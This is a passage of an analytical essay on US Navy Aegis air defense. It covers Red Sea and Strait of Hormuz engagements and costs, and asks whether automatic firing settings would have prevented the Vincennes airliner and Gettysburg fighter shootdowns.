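The Navy fired more air defense missiles in 15 months than in the previous 30 years, according to Task & Purpose (*In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles*). The *Eisenhower*'s group alone fired 155 Standard Missiles before it went home in the summer of 2024 (Trevithick, 2024, *770 Weapons Expended By Eisenhower Carrier Strike Group*). The table doesn't cover the renewed fighting of spring 2025.

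Military.com's *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) says the ships used 220 missiles and 160 shells in 380 separate engagements. Those rounds add up to exactly 380, so the engagement figure is probably the number of rounds fired. McLane said the Navy had used about two rounds per incoming missile, but crews often fire in pairs, so that ratio isn't a hit rate.

Counts of attacks on warships are even less consistent. Cooper said in February 2024 that only a small percentage of Houthi weapons were aimed at Navy ships. Two months later, Navy Secretary Carlos Del Toro said American warships had been directly attacked more than 130 times in six months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Navy down $1 billion in munitions* (2024). Either the Houthis had changed targets quickly, or Del Toro's figure included attacks on merchant ships that the Navy was protecting. Air Force Times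 described a chart from a later Navy investigation that shows more than 200 attempted Houthi attacks on Navy forces by December 2024.

TWZ's *USS Carney Defends Itself From Missile Attack, Tanker Reportedly Hit* suggests that the Pentagon also had a reason to play these attacks down, because it wanted to avoid escalating the conflict. The article also suggests that the Houthis may have targeted warships before officials acknowledged it.

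### What no hits can prove

The figure of zero hits is easier to believe than the others. A destroyer has about 300 people aboard and has to go into port for serious repairs, so a damaging hit would be hard to hide. Near misses are much easier to hide, as the first statement about *Gravely* showed.

If 200 attacks each had the same chance of hitting a ship and none did, that would be good evidence that the chance was below about 1.5 percent. At that upper limit, 20 attacks arriving together could still produce at least one hit 26 percent of the time, even if the ship handled the twentieth missile as well as the first. The 1.5 percent estimate also counts every failed attack as a success for the defense, whatever the reason it failed. Robertson said that on some days none of the weapons the Houthis launched even reached the Red Sea.

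Van Tol thought in early 2024 that the Houthi missiles didn't appear to be very high-performance, and CENTCOM's statements at the time mostly described one or two targets at once. Some later fights were larger. McLane said the destroyer *Spruance* shot down three ballistic missiles, three anti-ship cruise missiles and seven drones in one fight in 2024. The length of that fight hasn't been published, but it still fell short of the Soviet raid that Aegis was built to stop. No public account describes a dozen fast sea-skimming missiles reaching a ship within the same minute.

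The campaign gave better evidence of how Aegis performs than rehearsed test shots at drones, because crews who didn't know when an attack would come repeatedly detected, identified and shot down real weapons, including ballistic missiles, over many months. However, a former destroyer commander told Ziezulewicz that it was "lucky" no ship had been hit, and that a badly aligned Phalanx or a malfunctioning missile could be enough for a ship to be hit.

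### Which firing settings did the crews use?

Captains and sailors have said a good deal about these fights, but not which firing settings their ships used. Robertson declined to discuss the weapons *Carney* used, and details of the engagements are secret, according to Naval News' *USS Carney Commander Comments on Destroyer Repairs and "Battle Luck"*. Holmes, a former naval officer, told Navy Times that he had "no idea what specific doctrine our ships are using in the Red Sea".

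Robertson and Smith both describe a person deciding whether to shoot. The 9 to 20 seconds they give is close to the 18 seconds assumed earlier for Semi-Auto and much shorter than the 40 for Manual. Both details would fit Semi-Auto or Auto SM. They could also fit Auto-Special, if a captain used those seconds to decide whether to stop the computer.

*Gravely*'s last shot is the one most likely to have been fired automatically. At one nautical mile, the missile was six seconds from impact, and captains say they need at least nine. But the crew could have decided to use the Phalanx gun much earlier, so the timing doesn't prove that it fired by itself.

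Crews who mention "doctrine" or "pre-planned responses" may not mean Aegis doctrine statements. Robertson said in Military Times' *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* (2024) that the watch team was "doing all of our pre-planned responses". He might have meant doctrine statements, but sailors also use that phrase for drills they have memorized. *Mason*'s crew said they had developed their "doctrine", but the example they gave was clearing the decks.

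Crews sometimes got the kind of warning that Galluch's practice depends on. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the *Eisenhower*'s group, told *60 Minutes* that a surveillance drone would appear and an attack would follow five or ten minutes later. That is plenty of time to activate a prepared package of doctrine statements, but it is not known whether any captain did so.

### Cheap drones and limited magazines

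Trevithick puts the price of the newest SM-2 at about $2.53 million and the newest SM-6 at about $4.27 million. Some of the drones cost around $10,000, according to CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*. Firing two SM-2s at one of those drones therefore costs about 500 times as much as the drone. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, called this "just a terrible equation for us".

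But a missile's price should be compared with the damage the drone could do, not with the drone's price. If a drone has a one in ten chance of doing $100 million of damage to a ship, the expected loss is $10 million, so spending $5 million on two SM-2s is sensible even without counting the danger to sailors. McLane said captains weren't worried about the cost of missiles, "nor should they be". Sullivan's objection is stronger for the country as a whole, because the Houthis can replace drones much faster than American factories can replace missiles.

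The more immediate problem for a captain is running out of interceptors. *Carney* destroyed 65 Houthi drones and missiles during its deployment. Firing two interceptors at each would have taken 130, more than the 96 launch cells of a later destroyer. The Navy can't reload those cells at sea, so a ship that empties them has to leave for a port.

His crew therefore began using the five-inch gun on targets that flew predictably enough. The gun suits slow drones because the crew has time to fire again. If the gun can reach 8 km, a drone flying at 50 meters per second spends 160 seconds within range, while a cruise missile like the one that approached *Gravely* spends 26 seconds. The destroyer *O'Kane* also used its gun against drones while protecting a merchant convoy.

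Aircraft took over much of the remaining defense against drones. The *Eisenhower*'s air group commander told Janes that ships had first used mostly SM-2s and SM-6s against drones, until his jets took over some of the work. The Navy hurried to fit its fighters with more Sidewinders, short-range missiles that cost about $450,000 each. Using jets saved the ships' missiles, but it put more friendly aircraft near the drones, which made it harder to tell the two apart. In December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down one of the Navy's own fighters.

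### Tired crews and failing equipment

CBS News reports that the *Eisenhower* and its escorts spent almost eight months at sea with one short port call, in Greece. An officer told Ziezulewicz that the high-stress watch lasts the whole time a ship is in the Red Sea. He considers missiles simpler to deal with than drones, because a fast object coming out of Yemen is obviously a missile, while drones "just act like airplanes".

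Crews keep rechecking tracks in case the computer or a sailor has confused a drone with a friendly jet. They also have to adjust the radar for the sand, temperature and air conditions at their location.

Crew turnover and equipment outages make fatigue more dangerous. The former destroyer commander said it would be "a miracle" to keep one watch team together from basic training through deployment, because sailors leave for new assignments. He also said that radars and other systems regularly stop working. The Pentagon's testers reached a similar conclusion about reliability in 2025, after more than a year of combat.

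### From recorded fights to new software

Aegis records its engagements, but ships used to wait a long time for the analysis. Admiral James Kilby, then the Navy's second-ranking officer, recalled mailing tapes from a cruiser early in his career and waiting months for the results. McLane said the first Red Sea engagement took about 40 days to analyze, and by January 2025 an analysis took 48 hours.

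The review starts with the ship's own account of an engagement and the data from its radar and computers. A Navy tactics center and engineers at Dahlgren, APL and Lockheed Martin then study both, according to Eckstein (2024), *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks*. They immediately send the ship advice on tactics and settings, while other engineers look for faults that new software could fix.

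By March 2024, some ships in the region had received updates to help them counter drones. The carrier *Abraham Lincoln*'s group tested software changes before other ships received them, and trained against attacks modeled on the fighting in the Red Sea. Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, who led the tactics center, called the result "a significant increase in capability" but wouldn't describe the changes.

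Cooper said the crew of the destroyer *Stockdale* used analysis from San Diego at least three times to adjust the radar or their tactics in the six to nine hours before the Houthis attacked the ship, according to Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025).

The 2026 war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, shortened the cycle further. Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, who runs the Navy's combat system programs, said his office had found a weakness against drones, tested a fix and sent it to ships already under way. Taylor (2026), in *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*, reports that automated tests and simulated versions of the ships' computers made this possible.

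The speed seems real, since several officers describe it similarly. It is much less certain how much the changes helped, because everyone who has praised them publicly was responsible for them or for the ships that used them, and the Navy hasn't published before-and-after results for an update. Attacks also changed over the same period, so fewer close calls wouldn't by themselves show that the software had improved.

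### Under fire in the Strait of Hormuz

The war with Iran put Aegis destroyers much closer to enemy launchers. The Strait of Hormuz is about 39 km wide at its narrowest, so a ship in the middle is less than 20 km from land. A subsonic cruise missile launched from the nearest shore would reach it in about 65 seconds, compared with 86 seconds for the sea-skimming missile in the earlier examples. Hills and coastal clutter could hide the launch, and small boats could attack at the same time.

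In early May 2026, *Truxtun* and *Mason* entered the Persian Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz while Iran fired missiles and drones at them and sent fast boats. Defense officials described the attack to CBS News, which published *2 U.S. Navy destroyers transit Strait of Hormuz after dodging Iranian onslaught*. The Zambian Observer's *U.S. Navy Destroyers USS Truxtun and USS Mason Repel Iranian Attack*, which relays the CBS report, says neither ship was hit. Apache helicopters and other aircraft helped, so the destroyers' weapons were only part of the defense.

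On May 7 the same two ships and *Rafael Peralta* came out again under a similar attack. CENTCOM said Iran had launched "multiple missiles, drones and small boats" and hit nothing (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Confirms Iranian Attack on U.S. Navy Destroyers in Strait of Hormuz*). President Trump said the ships had "easily" knocked down the missiles. CENTCOM didn't say how many missiles there were, what type they were or how far away the ships stopped them, so it is impossible to judge how easy it was.

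Counts for single ships are rare, but *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that *Spruance* shot down 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its 2026 deployment. The ship also fired dozens of Tomahawks at targets in Iran. Each Tomahawk it carried took up space that could have held one large interceptor.

By contrast, *US destroyers flee Sea of Oman after Iran Navy's warning shots* (2026), published in June by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, claimed that cruise missiles and drones had forced American destroyers to withdraw. In September, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit two destroyers with ballistic missiles, as reported in Naval Today's *Iran says ballistic missiles struck two US Navy destroyers* (2026). CENTCOM had repeatedly denied earlier Iranian claims of hits in the spring. The September claim is unconfirmed.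 Photographs of damage, casualty notices or an unplanned stay in a shipyard would be better evidence than a statement from either side.

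## Why have Aegis ships shot down the wrong aircraft?

In both known cases, the crew of an Aegis cruiser came to believe that a harmless aircraft was attacking, and the captain decided to fire. USS *Vincennes* destroyed an Iranian airliner on July 3, 1988, killing all 290 people aboard, although the ship's computers had the airliner's correct altitude and IFF code. USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter on December 22, 2024, and narrowly missed another, after weeks of trouble with its IFF and data link. More automation might have saved the airliner, but it would have helped the fighter less because the computers were missing much of the same information the crew lacked.

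### The recorded flight and the reported one

The fullest account of the first case is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The ship's tapes recorded radar tracks, IFF replies and most of the buttons that operators pressed, so Fogarty's team could compare the data with what the sailors remembered.

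That morning *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:17 local time, four minutes after the cruiser opened fire. The ship's officers had some reason to expect a fighter. The airport also served the military, and Iran had moved F-14s there about a week earlier. F-14 patrols had begun at 10:30 on each of the previous two days. The airliner was also 27 minutes late, so it didn't match the timetable in the ship's combat information center.

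The radar data show an ordinary climb at about 380 knots, inside the airliner's assigned corridor. The crew's reports and memories differ more and more from the data as the aircraft gets closer:

| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 feet | Unknown, assumed enemy |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 feet | An F-14 |
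| 10:22 | 20 | About 10,000 feet | Starting to descend |
| 10:23 | 15 | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet and descending |

Under its standing orders, the naval task force in the Gulf treated every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and a sailor gave the aircraft this first label as it crossed the coast. The ship's doctrine also included an identification statement, but it covered only tracks faster than 1,150 knots.

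The F-14 label came from a misleading IFF reply. Only military aircraft use IFF Mode II, while military and civil aircraft both use Mode III. Aegis automatically queried the airliner and recorded only the Mode III code that the control tower had assigned. But the identification supervisor had a separate unit that queried whatever was at a chosen spot. He pointed it at the airliner's position over the airport and left it on that spot for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. At some point the unit showed a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because an atmospheric duct was carrying signals unusually far that day.

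Four large screens in the CIC showed the senior officers each track's position and speed. Operators could add short labels to tracks, and about four minutes before the launch one of them labeled the airliner an F-14. The screens couldn't show live altitude. To find it, an officer had to select the track and read a number from a small panel on a console, then check again later to see whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The captain, Will Rogers, left those panels to his operators.

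The tactical information coordinator, who also believed that the aircraft was an F-14, repeatedly called out that it was descending and speeding up. The officer advising Rogers on air defense passed this on without checking the panel in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said later. Navy doctors who advised the investigation suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already expect. About three minutes before the launch, one officer stood up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

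Some of the wrong altitudes may be ones that people remembered from after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling. An air controller remembered 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's actual altitude 33 seconds after the hit. But this can't explain the reports that the airliner was descending, because they began before the launch.

### Who fired, and in which setting?

Rogers had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles if the aircraft ignored his warnings, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar signal from it. At 10:24:05 he turned the firing key. Two SM-2s left the ship 17 seconds later, and the first hit the airliner after another 21 seconds.

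The first entry in the published report's list of doctrine statements is redacted, so the report doesn't include the firing setting. But the record of button presses nearly rules out automatic firing. The missile systems supervisor requested an illuminator more than 20 times without getting one, because the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator hadn't completed the authorization. The coordinator, who had little experience when the captain gave him the job, pressed the wrong button five times when the computer prompted him to select a weapon. He pressed the right one three seconds after Rogers turned the key. The supervisor then had to authorize the firing as well.

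In Auto-Special, the computer would have done all this, so the sequence fits Manual or perhaps Semi-Auto. The Phalanx gun that still worked was in an automatic mode, but its own "hold fire" setting was on.

### The reused track number

The airliner's track number changed during the flight, which may have added to the confusion. *Vincennes* first numbered it 4474. The frigate *Sides*, about 18 nautical miles away, numbered it 4131. When the computers matched both tracks to the same aircraft, *Vincennes* switched to 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, a British destroyer assigned 4474 to a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 nautical miles away.

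Anyone who still thought of the airliner as 4474 and entered that number would then have seen another aircraft's speed and altitude. The tapes show that a *Vincennes* operator selected the new 4474 for five seconds, while it was flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 to 450 knots, about 65 knots too fast. The match suggests a mix-up but doesn't prove one, because a sailor expecting an F-14 might also have remembered too high a speed.

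Fogarty ruled out the possibility that the data link gave two aircraft the same number at once, but a person could still have entered an old number. The tapes don't include what the captain and his two main advisers did at their consoles, so nobody can check whether one of them looked up the wrong aircraft.

### What critics dispute

Fogarty found no negligence by the crew. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, mainly blamed Iran for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it. No one was disciplined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. In a covering memo for the U.S. Department of Defense report, the defense secretary ordered that an administrative censure be withdrawn.

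The Pentagon's first public account was wrong in ways that favored the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares it with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the plane was diving, flying faster than 500 miles per hour and outside its air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing, flying at 400 to 475 miles per hour and inside the corridor.

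The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, conducted its own inquiry, and its council considered it that December, according to ICAO papers. *Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989) includes the finding that the airliner's crew were properly qualified. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body’s Ruling on Airbus Downing* reports that only one request for identification was specific to the airliner and that *Vincennes* couldn't hear the pilots talking to air traffic control, two findings that weaken the case against the pilots.

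Silence was roughly what Rogers and his officers should have expected from an ordinary airliner, but they treated it as a sign of hostility. Most of the warnings addressed an unidentified aircraft or an Iranian fighter, and half went out on a military frequency. Fogarty himself called the Navy's standard warnings ambiguous and thought the pilots were probably too busy during the climb to listen to the emergency frequency. The ship had only one radio that could reach civil aircraft, and retuning it could take an hour.

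Iran disputed the whole American account and told the World Court that the airliner had been in Iranian airspace. It also accused the United States of provoking its forces, and some analysts blamed Rogers for being too aggressive, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Iran Air Flight 655*. Fogarty's report supports part of this criticism by confirming that *Vincennes* entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight, but it also says that the gunboats had fired on the cruiser's helicopter first. Even if they did, that doesn't show that the ship needed to follow them under a civil air route.

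*Sides* didn't have Aegis, but its crew tracked the same aircraft, read a civil IFF code and watched it climb, and its captain decided that it was no threat. He was under less pressure, because *Sides* wasn't in the gunfight and the airliner wasn't heading for his ship, but his crew still had enough information from older equipment to make the right decision.

### *Gettysburg* fires on its own jets

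The crew of *Vincennes* misread sensors that were working, whereas the crew of *Gettysburg* had less information. *Gettysburg* was running air defense for the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea, hours after the carrier's first strikes on Yemen. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the crew expected, and the carrier group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

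The Navy published its investigation in December 2025, with many redactions. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes several faults that overlapped that night:

- The IFF system sometimes showed old replies, failed to show a current military mode, or failed to match its replies with tracks from CEC.
- Link 16 had dropped out repeatedly. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) puts the evening's long outage at about three hours.
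- The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots.
- The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

The watch in the CIC changed while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators didn't know about the IFF fault. Some of the crew believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, so they had no reason to think that two jets shown as unknown on the screens were friendly. The crew then mistook a returning jet for an anti-ship cruise missile.

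The ship fired an SM-2 at an F/A-18F Super Hornet that had been refueling other aircraft. Its two crew members first thought the missile was chasing a drone. They ejected when it turned towards them, just before it hit. The pilot of a second Super Hornet, about a minute behind, used the afterburners to speed up, and the next SM-2 passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire, and the published accounts don't explain why.

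The strike group's battle watch captain oversaw operations for the group's commander. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but according to Air Force Times, the watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

No public account names the firing setting. Investigators criticized the captain's "decision to shoot", which suggests that a person had to order each engagement, though it doesn't completely exclude Auto-Special. The table puts the two cases side by side:

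| | *Vincennes*, 1988 | *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the sensors recorded | A climbing aircraft with a civil IFF code | Returning jets, with failing IFF and recently reduced radar coverage |
| What the displays showed | An F-14 label, with no live altitude on the large screens | Unknown aircraft |
| What the crew believed | A fighter was diving at the ship | A cruise missile was attacking |
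| Who decided to fire | The captain, with the task force commander's agreement | The captain |
| Firing setting | Manual or perhaps Semi-Auto | Not published |
| Result | Airliner destroyed, 290 dead | One jet destroyed, one missed, no serious injuries |

### Two captains, two standards

The Navy relieved *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes the finding that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". Investigators said that he had little awareness of the situation and that his team couldn't help him regain it.

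Rogers also relied on a team that gave him a false picture, but Fogarty found that he had acted prudently. The outcomes differed partly because the investigations used different tests. Fogarty asked whether the decision made sense given the information the captain had received. The later investigators considered the "totality of information available", including what the crew could have found out. Rogers would have done much worse by that test, because the correct altitude was on a panel a few feet away. Hodges might have done better by Fogarty's test, although investigators thought he could have understood and reduced the equipment problems before that night.

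The later standard seems better for preventing accidents, since it gives captains a reason to look for gaps in their ship's information. But it seems less fair to punish one captain for faults that his superiors had also left uncorrected. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the strike group. The Navy says it held others accountable too, but hasn't published their names or penalties.

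### Would more automation have prevented the mistakes?

When Fogarty's findings leaked in 1988, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that they blamed the operators rather than Aegis. If that is right, *Vincennes* is the best case for more automation, which Scharre has suggested might have helped. Fogarty came close to the same view, writing that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had used only the information from the command-and-decision element.

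One way to test this is to apply the invented Auto-Special statement from the earlier example of a missile, an airliner and a friendly jet. The values are those recorded around the time of launch, except for the closest approach, which follows from the airliner's recorded course and bearing:

| Condition in the statement | Flight 655 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile or assumed enemy | Assumed enemy | Meets |
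| No valid friendly or civil IFF reply | Civil code | Fails |
| Speed above 390 knots | 385 knots | Fails, barely |
| Height below 300 meters | About 3,950 meters | Fails |
| Within 30 km | About 18.5 km | Meets |
| Passes within 2 km of the ship | About 6.6 km | Fails |

Under that statement, the computer would not have fired on the airliner, but the statement was meant for low-flying missiles, and the crew feared an F-14 with bombs or a pilot on a suicide mission. A statement written for those threats would have had to include high aircraft. It might also have ignored Mode III replies, since Fogarty warned that an attacker could use them too. Under a rule to fire on any assumed enemy that was within 20 nautical miles and didn't answer warnings, the ship would have shot down the airliner earlier, at the distance where Rogers chose to wait.

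American officials disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought that correcting the altitude and the IFF code probably wouldn't have changed the outcome, because Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft coming from a military airfield and ignoring warnings. If Crowe was right, a computer that followed the same reasoning probably wouldn't have saved the airliner either. But Rogers had held his fire at 20 nautical miles because one piece of evidence was missing, which supports Crist's view. A correct report that the aircraft was climbing could well have made him wait again.

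Automation would therefore have helped most on the displays. Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and Fogarty wanted the separate IFF unit to follow the selected track. Both changes would have given the crew better information without letting the computer fire.

The *Gettysburg* incident is much weaker support for automatic firing. With no usable IFF reply and no friendly identity from Link 16, the computer could easily have treated the Super Hornets like the friendly jet with the broken transponder in the earlier example. A speed condition might have saved them, because a Houthi cruise missile flies at nearly 600 knots and a jet returning to land usually flies much slower. But the jets' speeds and heights aren't public, and a statement broad enough to catch drones would have needed a lower minimum speed.

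If the jets had met the criteria of an Auto-Special statement, the computer would have kept engaging them until someone intervened. At one jet a minute, the strike group's five-minute delay could have exposed about five of them to fire. The crew fired at two and held fire on the third. This shows that a person in the loop can sometimes stop a mistake from repeating, though it does little to excuse the crew.

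### How much does bad data explain?

Bad data explains why the Super Hornets appeared as unknown, but it doesn't fully explain why the crew decided they were missiles. Investigators found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. An unknown track heading for a carrier while jets are landing is often one of those jets. But the crew believed every friendly aircraft was already aboard, and a sensor fault alone could not have caused that belief.

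Faulty software could still cause the same mistake on other ships. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem found after the *Gettysburg* incident "was not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". If ships fired automatically on the unknown tracks this problem creates, the danger would extend across the fleet. The Navy says it has spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting Aegis deficiencies, including the IFF fault. In December 2025, officials said the repairs were still under way.

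On *Vincennes*, the bad data was a single IFF reply from the wrong place. Past experience probably made it more convincing. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Ships challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, and most airliners passed unchallenged. In one week that July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control center alone. But a sailor who had seen mostly military aircraft challenged could reasonably conclude that an aircraft worth challenging was nearly always military.

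### What the organizations had left undone

Organizational failure explains the most about *Gettysburg*, because the IFF and Link 16 problems had gone on for weeks. TWZ reports that information about them didn't travel properly up the chain of command, and it didn't reach the people who took over the watch that night either. With a better handover, the new operators could have known not to treat a missing IFF reply as evidence, at no cost and without new software.

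The cruiser had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. It took no part in planning the strikes on Yemen, and not every unit received that night's air defense plan. When commanders reassigned strike aircraft to defend the group, Hodges was so surprised that he called his superiors. One strike group official told investigators that a joint exercise had lasted only two days and the ships "never really got a chance to learn" from it.

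U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that a subordinate who sees a mistake keeps speaking up until somebody listens, whereas the officer on *Vincennes* who suggested that the aircraft was commercial did so only once.

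The failures before the *Vincennes* shootdown were less obvious, but they fit the same explanation. The Navy sent the ship to the Gulf on five days' notice, so it missed two of the usual exercises for that deployment. Rogers reorganized the watch and gave his main air defense adviser a second job as a radio talker, leaving the adviser less time to check the aircraft himself. Ships in the Gulf received their first airline timetable only five days before the shootdown. Fogarty still judged the crew adequately trained. Nothing in his report shows that the missed exercises caused the mistake, though practice with more civil traffic might have made the crew slower to assume an attack.

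Neither shootdown would have happened without human error, since either captain could have waited. But blaming only the last decision would not fix the displays, the faulty IFF or the lack of team training for the next captain. More automatic firing would not have fixed those problems either.

### Are Aegis crews as reliable as Scharre thought?

Scharre judged in 2018 that Aegis crews show high reliability, meaning they handle dangerous, complex equipment with very few accidents because they practice constantly and look for failures before they cause harm. He had good reasons, including the crew's care with the firing key and Captain Galluch's testing of doctrine statements.

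*Gettysburg* does badly by the same measures. People who knew equipment was failing didn't warn the next watch, and the strike group rarely trained with *Gettysburg*, which ran its air defense. The ship's crew also had to work for days with an intermittent fault, unlike the crew Scharre watched at the training center.

The absence of such mistakes between 1988 and 2024 was also weaker evidence of safety than it looked. In the 30 years before the Red Sea fighting, the Navy had fired fewer air defense missiles than the roughly 220 it used there in 15 months. Even if each earlier missile had a 1.4 percent chance of hitting the wrong aircraft, there was nearly a 5 percent chance that 220 of them would all avoid that mistake. The two missiles fired at the Super Hornets were about 0.9 percent of the Red Sea total, if the tally includes them. The error rate may therefore not have risen, and the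 Red Sea fighting may only have been the first in a long time with enough firing to reveal the problem.

In the crews' favor, the public record shows only one incident of this kind among the more than 30 Navy warships that took part in the fighting, despite false radar returns, long watches and drones that look like aircraft. The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives, and the admiral who oversaw the investigation recommended sending it to dozens of units. Learning from an accident is also part of high reliability. But a careful crew would have treated the failing IFF as a warning before a jet was lost, so Scharre's judgment fits the crews he met better than it fits the Aegis fleet as a whole.
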